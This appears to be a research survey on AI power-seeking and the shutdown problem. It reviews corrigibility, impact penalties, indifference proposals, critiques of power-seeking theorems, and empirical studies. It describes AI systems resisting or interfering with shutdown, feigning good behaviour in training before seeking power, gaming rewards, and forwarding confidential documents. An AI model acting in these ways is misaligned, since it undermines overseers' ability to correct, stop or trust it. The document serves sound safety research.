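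They also expect such a machine to protect its own existence, sometimes to gain more power for itself than for people, and perhaps to give people false beliefs about one another when that helps them coordinate. They recommend favouring better actions without always choosing the best, partly because the measure may omit something important. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already cautiously suggested that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility.

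Of the proposals that mention power, this one has the most moral content and gives up the least usefulness, because its purpose is to help people do more. That purpose also gives a machine many uses for power.

### Penalizing changes in the agent's own power

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve. Turner developed it before the power-seeking theorems to limit the damage from misspecified objectives. A factory robot sent to the wrong place may break equipment on the way, and correcting its objective afterwards won't repair the equipment. Turner hoped an agent that preserved its ability to pursue many other goals would also remain able to pursue the right one.

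As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, designers supply the main reward function R, a set of auxiliary reward functions and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s. With one common choice of scale, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × (|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a₀)| + …) / (Q₁(s, a₀) + Q₂(s, a₀) + …)

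A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The vertical bars mean that losing an ability costs as much as gaining one.

In the ten-outcome example, suppose many auxiliary functions assign random values between 0 and 1 to the outcomes. On average, shutdown is worth 0.5, the best running outcome is worth 0.9, and the absolute difference between the two is about 0.42. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the penalty for continuing to run is therefore about 0.84λ. If doing nothing leaves the agent running, the penalty for shutting down is about 0.46λ.

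The choice of baseline thus determines which option the penalty discourages. When the woman's son reaches for the care robot's switch, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so the robot is penalized for stopping him. But if he asks the robot to switch itself off, doing nothing keeps it on, so it is penalized for obeying.

Another difficulty is that λ may be high enough to prevent sudden takeovers but still permit gradual ones. Suppose each step raises everything the agent can attain by 10 per cent, compared with doing nothing from its current position. Multiplying its power by 1,000 then takes 73 steps and incurs a total penalty of 7.3λ, ignoring discounting. The same increase in a single step would incur a penalty of 999λ.

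Turner reported that in early tests, AUP agents behaved conservatively in toy grid worlds, even when the auxiliary reward functions were random and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, where it added little computational overhead and did not reduce performance on the intended task. However, Turner does not claim in his dissertation to have found a reliable way of preventing power-seeking.

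AUP works even with random auxiliary goals, so it can tolerate large errors in moral content, though not in the baseline. It is a design feature and protects other people only indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that measures of this kind don't track how much influence a bystander's own actions have. The penalty also applies to useful changes, so keeping it small is easy for a robot that carries boxes across a room but much harder for one that has to build a hospital.

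### Accepting correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators see as a correction, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist. Such a system would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also tend to repair a broken shutdown button and would preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed.

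One proposal, called utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutdown. Let Uₓ be its ordinary utility function and Uᵧ the one that takes over when someone presses the button. *Utility indifference* gives the compensation as

θ = max E[Uₓ] − max E[Uᵧ]

In the ten-outcome example, suppose the best running outcome is worth 10 under Uₓ and a safe shutdown is worth 4 under Uᵧ. The compensation is then 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button and gains nothing by preventing a press.

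Such an agent also has no reason to repair a broken button. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who helped write *Corrigibility*, found another flaw, involving the minus sign in front of Uᵧ. The worse shutdown looks when the compensation is set, the more the agent receives. If shutdown looks worth 1 but turns out to be worth 4, the agent ends up with 13. *Corrigibility* concluded that no proposal had yet met all the paper's aims, leaving the problem "wide-open".

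Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is difficult. Under conditions that look innocuous, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even if they have to give something up to do so, and more patient agents will give up more. The basic reason is that an agent with a preference between what happens if it is shut down and what happens if it isn't will try to get the outcome it prefers.

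According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, this reasoning leaves out what an agent learns from a request. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street but drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down may also be evidence that something is wrong.

Suppose the care robot thinks continuing its work has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −500, and is otherwise worth 4. Shutdown is worth 0, and continuing has an expected value of about 3.5. The son always asks it to stop if a disaster is coming, and asks 5 per cent of the time when none is coming. If he asks, the chance of disaster rises to about 2 per cent and the expected value of continuing falls to about −5.9, so the robot shuts down.

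This kind of deference lasts only while the robot thinks the son may know something it doesn't. If it has already ruled out a disaster, his request won't change what it does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even if it has the same payoffs as a perfectly rational human. Some measures that seem likely to help can make matters worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents the shutdown command separately from the person's preferences about tasks, and requires that neither depend on the other.

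Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference priority over everything else. His agent has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The fourth score extends AUP to agents that can't observe their whole environment. In the single-step model, the agent scores +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without it. If the task score lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, the task can change the total by at most 20 points, so any weight above 10 on deference outweighs it. (Nayebi's full conditions are stricter because the other scores also count.)

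These weights work because the task score has a limit, unlike the utilitarian total that could outgrow any fixed penalty.

Nayebi also allows for errors in the agent's learned objective and its planning. In the single-step case, the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the combined error. The guarantee requires the error in the objective to be small in every possible history, including those that rarely or never came up in training. Meeting that condition may be the hardest part in practice.

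*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead starts from an existing goal and claims to turn it into one under which the agent shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the shutdown command, and otherwise does its work. An extension is supposed to carry these properties over to any new agents the agent creates.

Corrigibility limits a machine's power only over the people who give it orders, which is its main weakness as a moral ideal. If Ana alone owns the machine, it may let her switch it off at any moment and still help her seize Ben's land. Nayebi calls corrigibility an "amoral" target and proves that it neither implies nor follows from a net benefit to people. His guarantee of a benefit holds only if the overseer stops the machine whenever stopping it would be better and the shutdown itself is expected to do no harm. Waiting for approval also takes time, which matters little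 when a robot is ordering groceries but could be fatal in an emergency.

### Agents whose goal is shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that designers might be able to instill this goal through reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some dangerous forms of instrumental convergence. The goal could also act as a tripwire, because an AI that developed a dangerous ability that let it escape its restrictions would have a reason to use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert people to the ability.

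In the ten-outcome example, this is the simplest minority objective, but it is nearly useless if the agent can choose shutdown freely. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except a "death" state, which has a reward of 0. Under the best policy, the agent goes straight to that state without doing any work.

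To get useful work from the agent, the owner would have to keep the switch out of its reach and use it only when the agent had finished a task. The agent might then find that misbehaving gets it switched off sooner than working does. Soares and colleagues raised a form of this objection, that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the objection, but whether it does depends on how capable the agent is. An agent that can't do much damage may get switched off soonest by working well, while a very capable one could probably frighten its owner into switching it off within minutes.

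Small errors matter here too. If the designers intended the agent's goal to be a single shutdown, but it learned the goal of staying off for good, it would have the same reason to seek power as the robot whose owner keeps switching it back on. Few moral theories value a machine's shutdown for its own sake, so this goal is best understood as a design feature.

### No preference about how long to run

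An agent that wants neither to stay on nor to stop would avoid both problems, but a small change can break ordinary indifference. If an agent values a short run and a long run equally, adding one paperclip to the long run makes it prefer the long run. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *incomplete preferences*, which can leave them with no preference between two options even after one is improved. For example, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Assigning a single number to each flavour cannot represent all three attitudes.

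Thornley's agent has preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers more paperclips to fewer if both runs last two steps, but has no preference between a one-step run and a two-step run, however many paperclips either contains. He defines having no preference by behaviour, so the agent chooses at random when it must choose between runs of different lengths.

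If the ten-outcome example involves no uncertainty, this agent might therefore choose at random between shutting down at once and an outcome in which it keeps running. Thornley replies that a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run. It will think that every possible length has some chance of occurring whichever action it takes, and he argues that it will then refuse to give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

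In his numerical example, an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make two.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
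| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, and allows it. The argument requires resistance to reduce the number of paperclips at a given length. If it didn't, the two options would tie at each length, and the proof would no longer rule out resistance.

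The proposal is unusually robust to errors in moral content. Designers could completely fail to give the agent good values and still get an agent that lets people switch it off, because the proof works for nearly any preferences between runs of the same length. They would still have to train the agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths, which Thornley expects to be easier than giving it good values because it is simple. In training, the agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length, and it can't see its earlier choices. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose almost evenly between lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

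The same paper objects that this measure of success hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect 100. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, but it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it does as well as possible at whichever length it picks. The paper compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. Thornley anticipates a similar charge and answers that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the two situations to the other, whereas his agent has no preference between lengths. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent's owner still gets 49.5 fewer coins on average than if the agent always extended the game.

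*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different objection, that an agent of this kind treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain. After the son orders a shutdown, the care robot may have only a one-in-a-million chance of running tomorrow. If it ignores how small that chance is, it might spend its last hour preparing for tomorrow's work instead of making sure the woman has her medicine within reach.

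An agent that lets people switch it off can still take things while it runs. With more iron, Thornley's agent can make more paperclips in a run of any given length, so it has a reason to take Ana's iron unless its other values or someone else prevents it. Even without good moral content, incomplete preferences can remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but not the incentive to acquire resources.

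## Whether a count over all objectives predicts a chosen moral one

Designers pick objectives such as Thornley's incomplete preferences, or Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, for their content rather than drawing them at random, and then try to train a machine to have them. The fifth premise is that a chosen moral objective will nevertheless probably favour what most objectives favour. The theorems do not establish this, because they define "most" by counting objectives, without weighting each one by how likely designers are to end up with it.

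### Swapped values and learned values

Thorstad illustrates the problem with the two-room environment that he adapted for Dreamland. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state in the right-hand room, the agent goes right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have after a swap, so Thorstad calls facts about swapped values "motivationally inert".

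He thinks defenders of the theorems most plausibly mean that an agent that wants to shut down could easily have had one of the swapped sets of values if its design or training had been slightly different. Most of those sets favour avoiding shutdown, so on this reading anyone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid it.

Thorstad doubts that learned values could easily have been different. In his example, he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. With other parents, genes and schooling he might conceivably have had the reverse values, but he does not think he avoided them by luck. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime would be the best act in 18 of them. Adding the two crimes raises the share of assignments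 that favour crime from one-half to three-quarters, but it hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

Thorstad makes the same point about a superintelligent machine, which he says could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning. In his 2024 paper, he also objects that the theorems concern machines wise enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with a kind of learning too simple to capture how people reason. Since the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, he thinks they show at most that designers should use some judgement.

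In the ten-outcome example, suppose designers train a machine to rank shutdown highest, and training succeeds 98 per cent of the time and otherwise assigns the ten values at random. The machine will then prefer to keep running in 1.8 per cent of training runs. The nine-to-one count applies only to the failures, and the failure rate can't be worked out from it.

### Landing near the intended objective

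A defender can give up random arrangements and still argue from the number of possible outcomes. Designers aim at one objective, but training may give the machine a slightly different one. A strong optimizer then searches many outcomes for the one with the highest score, and it will find the one whose score is raised most by the errors in its objective.

This is a good reply to Thorstad's claim that the number of bad options hardly matters, but it depends on how the errors are related. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and every harmful outcome in which the machine keeps running is worth −3. The machine's learned value for each harmful outcome has a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that at least one harmful outcome looks better than shutdown.

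| Number of harmful outcomes | A separate error for each outcome | One error shared by all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.13% |

Errors might be separate if the machine had to learn each outcome's value individually, but they would be shared if it had learned a slightly wrong weight for harm in general. The crimes in Thorstad's example are closer to the shared case, since whatever stops him from robbing the old lady also stops him from blackmailing and murdering her. Random swaps are an extreme version of the separate case, because a swapped value is unrelated to what the outcome is like.

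The gap in value between good and bad outcomes also matters. If the harmful outcomes were worth −5 instead of −3, even a thousand separate errors would mislead the machine less than one time in 3,000. Errors can therefore be much larger before they mislead the machine if its objective counts taking control from people as a grave wrong rather than a minor one.

### Whether errors resemble swaps

Thorstad describes several trained agents that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Designers wanted another agent to stack one Lego brick on another but rewarded it for the height of the brick's top, so it turned the brick on end and let it fall. A third learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments.

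In each of these cases, the agent pursued something that the reward measured directly or that had accompanied success in training. One mistaken feature changed the value of every state that had it, so the errors were largely shared across states. None of them looks like a random swap, which might have given the reward for watered tomatoes to an arbitrary state, such as standing in a corner. This supports Thorstad's view that a count of swaps is a poor guide to what training produces.

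However, errors of this kind can favour power more than random swaps do. In another of Thorstad's cases, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were common it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are a means to opening chests, as money was a means in the environment where a small mistaken reward made an agent hoard it. When a machine is trained to relieve poverty, money will accompany success in nearly every training episode, but it will rarely appear when a machine is trained to answer questions truthfully. The content of a moral objective therefore affects which mistakes a machine is likely to make, as well as what it does when training succeeds.

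*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a further reason to expect a bias, claiming that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A machine with such a goal would behave well as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalize anything else. It would therefore receive high rewards, which would strengthen the goal. After training, it would notice that its situation had changed and seek power more directly.

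If this is right, the errors that survive training include the ones supervisors most need to catch. But a machine that shares its supervisors' values would also behave well and earn high rewards. The mechanism better explains why training might fail to remove a power-seeking goal than how the machine acquired one. To explain how it acquired one, the paper relies on a separate argument that very capable machines will probably develop broad misaligned goals.

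Thorstad expects mistakes to become less frequent and less varied as machines become more capable and train in more environments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive. But a model can give the right explanation and still act differently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door, it fetched the key and reached its goal every time. In another environment, where the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When one of two paths contained a useless key, the agent took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

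The paper conjectures that the agent had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt did not always override this association. The error is systematic and involves an object that is usually a means, but it is minor, since the agent lost little by picking up the key. This fits Thorstad's view that imperfect goals are common, and that the claim that goals will be catastrophic needs a further argument.

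### Desires drawn at random

Even if a machine's desires are random, it is not obvious that the machine would seek power. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that they would be random, because he thinks training a machine for a task is more likely to make it want to do that task than to give it any of countless other desires. He sets this doubt aside to work out what would follow if the desires of a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, were sampled at random from all possible desires.

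Sia's desires assign a number to every "world", meaning every way things could turn out, including what she does. Gallow assumes that these numbers are drawn with the same expected value for every world, that numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and that one world's number gives no information about another's. He then proves that, given any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them would give her power.

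This does not make every option equally likely to be the best of three or more. Gallow finds three biases, and the first is towards options that leave less to chance. Sia values an option A at

∑ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here D(W) is how much she desires world W, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if she chooses A. If the values of D follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this expected value has a standard deviation of

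σ × √(∑ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an option's expected value is σ if its result is certain and σ/2 if it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, because very high and very low values tend to cancel out in an average. An option needs an unusually high value to be the best, so options with certain results are the best more often. In Gallow's illustration, three options that differ only in how much they leave to chance have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best.

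Gallow doesn't think this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. For example, a machine that improves its own mind may be unable to predict what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement can leave more to chance.

There is also a bias towards preserving desires, which Bostrom did predict. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gets her the better of two worlds by her present standards, while changing them gets her only one world. When the values of all three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, two times in three the best world is one where she keeps her desires.

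The remaining bias is towards keeping choices open. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can each day either take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, one plan takes the first prize and nine plans begin by waiting. If each plan is equally likely to be best, she has a nine in ten chance of waiting on the first day, the same ratio as in the ten-outcome example.

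A bias toward having more choices can lead Sia to risk her survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing gives her more possible choices later, so, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires who commits to a plan at the start will probably play. The same bias may or may not turn her against people, who could take choices away from her but also create new ones.

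Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, because an option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. Gallow is more sceptical than Tarsney, who expects power to matter a good deal to agents with a real chance of controlling nearly everything.

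In a forum exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen objected that Gallow's proof compares pairs of options, which is the wrong comparison when each option is a whole sequence of actions. Gillen imagined an agent that either makes a million small changes to the world or first improves its technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Any two sequences might be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all of the best sequences begin by improving technology. Determining whether agents tend to seek power requires comparing all the sequences that begin with one action against all those that begin with another.

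A small example shows why this objection is partly right. A dial starts at 0, and the agent has three steps. At the first step, it can move the dial up by 1, move it down by 1, or build a tool. At each later step, it must move the dial up or down, by 10 if it has the tool and by 1 otherwise. There are twelve possible sequences of actions, four for each first step. Without the tool, the dial can end at −3, −1, 1 or 3. With the tool, it can end at −20, 0 or 20.

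| What the agent's desires depend on | How often the best sequence begins with the tool |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions, with a separate random value for each | 1/3 |
| The dial's final position, with a separate random value for each | 3/7 |
| Only how high the dial ends, or only how low | Always |

Gillen is right that the comparison should be between first steps, but it favours the tool only if the agent's desires have the right structure. The tool has no advantage under Gallow's assumption that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. If the agent always wants more of something, or always less, the tool is the best first step. Maximizing total welfare has this structure, while setting the dial at exactly 1 does not.

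Before Gillen put the objection in this form, Gallow had pointed out that two opposing biases affect plans for gaining power. There are more such plans, but they are less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger in Gillen's kind of case. Gillen replied with a version meant to remove both biases, in which the number of actions is the same with and without better technology and the result of every action is certain. Even then, Gillen acknowledged, the answer depends somewhat on how one samples the desires.

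### Objectives consistent with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the count to training. They consider only the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training is optimal, which they call the *training-compatible goal set*, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level. In training, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour therefore fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

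The theorem concerns an agent that enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down or go on to states it can keep revisiting. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped reward function still fits everything the agent did there. If there are *n* such states and the agent is patient enough, at least *n* reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours it. The share that favours avoiding shutdown is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or nine-tenths when *n* is 9.

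In this model, unlike earlier ones, an agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect the reward for another state many times. The model also assumes that no reward is negative. Suppose the ten outcomes have values from 1 to 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent can stay in any running outcome indefinitely. Staying in a running outcome is then worth ten times its value. Even if shutdown has the highest value, 10, the agent does better by staying in the running outcome with value 9, which is worth 90.

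Negative rewards can reverse this result. If we subtract 11 from each value, the outcomes keep the same order but have values from −10 to −1. Staying in the best running outcome now gives a total ten times as negative as visiting it once, so shutdown is strictly best in nine-tenths of the assignments and ties for best in the rest. This matters for moral objectives that only count harms, such as minus the total suffering. That score is never positive, so the theorem does not cover it unless someone adds a constant, which can change whether the agent prefers to shut down.

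Krakovna and Kramar list most of these conditions as simplifying assumptions that future work should relax. The assumption about random choice matters most for moral objectives. Suppose the care robot trains in the woman's house and then moves permanently to a hospital. A goal of relieving pain everywhere fits its training, but so does a goal of relieving pain in the house and riding the lifts in the hospital. If the robot picks at random from all such goals, its moral training has no effect on what it values in the hospital. The assumption therefore comes close to building the fifth premise into the model.

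Turner criticized the assumption in a discussion of the paper. He described a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for the top right and look for cheese there. Most reward functions that fit the training would have sent it somewhere else, since they could assign any values to positions in new mazes. Turner's hypothesis, that the network had acquired motivations related to whatever had accompanied reward in training, predicted the result much better.

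Krakovna replied that the theorem predicts only that an agent will avoid shutdown, because most possible goals have that in common, and not which goal the agent will learn. She expected motivations like those of the mouse network to lead to some power-seeking too, because power had probably been associated with a lot of reward in training. This is plausible, but it depends on what an agent experienced in training rather than on a count of goals, so it could be true of a machine trained to accumulate money and false of one trained to accept correction.

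Krakovna also said the paper was not about language models. Experiments on these models can still test whether training in one kind of situation leaves a model's values undetermined in other situations.

### What models say

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses written principles in place of many individual human judgements. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested a constitution whose only principle was to do what is best for humanity. They trained a preference model, which scores other models' answers, on questions such as which response puts the good of humanity before the AI's own interests.

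According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the general principle produced a fairly well-aligned model that detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. More specific constitutions gave better control over particular values. One concern is that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" through its earlier training data, which may represent some perspectives more than others. This reliance on earlier training also counts against the picture of random swaps, since a vague instruction could work only because the model already associated the phrase with many related judgements.

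Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare moral theories more directly in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with Mistral-7B, a small language model that they had trained to be helpful but given no safety training. They then wrote four constitutions: consequentialist, Kantian, virtue-ethical and "subordinate". The subordinate constitution told the model to accept human authority and the role that people assigned to it.

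For each constitution, another model revised the helpful model's answers to the same set of harmful requests. For example, when a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a shop, the helpful model gives advice and the revised answer refuses. Del Pinal and colleagues trained one version on 500 revised answers from many categories of harm, along with 500 ordinary helpful answers. They trained two narrower versions on revised answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts, after removing answers that overlapped with certain other categories, such as weapons or misinformation.

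All the narrowly trained models did significantly better than the original on HarmBench, a general test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They also improved on categories that their training had left out. This would be unlikely if training picked at random among all the values that fit it, because a model trained only to refuse harassment would have no particular tendency to refuse requests about weapons.

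The content of the constitution also mattered. Each model answered a questionnaire about whether it would say, for example, that one should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The answers tended to match the theory the model had trained on, even on views that its narrow training examples did not cover. The theories also differed in how well their effects carried over. The constitutions that ranked highest for safety after broad training were not always the ones that ranked highest after narrow training.

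These results suggest that errors in a language model's values are usually shared across many situations. That reduces the danger from separate errors in a thousand outcomes, but it means one bad lesson can affect many situations. Del Pinal and colleagues took their idea from work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave on many others. Their study is limited as evidence about power, because Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023 and both tests measure only what it says. Even the questions about deference ask, for example, whether it would trust its own judgement over experts'.

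Other studies ask models about power more directly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews earlier questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 study has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It cautions that choosing KEEP does not show that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

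*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) keeps the scenarios the same and varies an added instruction. One instruction is to prioritize completing the objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources needed for it. Another is to be transparent, obey overrides, and not deceive or resist shutdown. A judge model decides whether each response proposes or endorses behaviour such as self-replication or avoiding shutdown. The comparison measures how far a short instruction can move a model's answers, but a model told to avoid interruption may endorse doing so simply because it is following the instruction.

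The scoring introduces further uncertainty. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests an open model, OLMo-3, for six types of instrumental behaviour at successive stages of training. A judge model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 determines which answers count as instrumental, so two nearly identical answers can be classified differently. The study also measures how often different judge models agree, since a rate of instrumental behaviour that depends heavily on the judge would be weak evidence about the model.

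### What models do

Choices in economic games are closer to action. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on small sets of examples, one reflecting the preferences of a rational agent and the other those of a Kantian agent that asks what would happen if everyone acted alike. The Kantian version cooperated at high rates when universal cooperation would have been best for the group. The same starting model thus behaved differently after training on different values.

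Both versions sometimes made choices that were not optimal given their stated beliefs. Even in these simple games, which involve neither shutdown nor power-seeking, a model's answers to a questionnaire would have predicted its play imperfectly.

Evidence about shutdown comes from models that can use tools. In the KEEP and STOP study, researchers gave leading models an unfinished task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and some interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish. The cause of this interference is uncertain. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked in a 2025 forum post whether such resistance reflects self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. A model told to finish a task may interfere because its instructions don't say that shutdown takes priority.

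*Instrumental Choices* (2026) sets out to measure how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviour. Any such measurement has to separate these two explanations. A low rate would not show that a model had safe values either, since the model may have failed to identify which instrumental actions would help.

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" test (Lynch et al., 2025) varied the goal assigned to a model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a slightly modified version of the test on models given character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of written rules. The study compared models trained on three forms of these rules, labeled assigned, value-grounded and bare, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. In its examples, the models with assigned and bare rules forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, while gpt-oss-20b declined on the same prompt.

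The same study found no egregious misalignment in its general test, but it found subtle misalignment after reinforcement learning based on the constitution. This appeared in 15.0 per cent of answers from the model with assigned rules, 32.5 per cent with bare rules and 40.5 per cent with value-grounded rules, compared with 1.0 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The study tagged some of these answers as politically sensitive, so the rates do not measure danger directly. Still, they show that how designers present rules can make a large difference, and that a model trained on good rules can behave worse than one without that training.

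Forwarding documents is also different from resisting shutdown or acquiring resources, and these experiments do not vary moral theories while measuring power-seeking actions. A closer test of the fifth premise would train four copies of one capable model, each on a different one of Del Pinal and colleagues' four constitutions. It would then give every copy the same tools, tasks and opportunities to gain power, and compare how often each took those opportunities.
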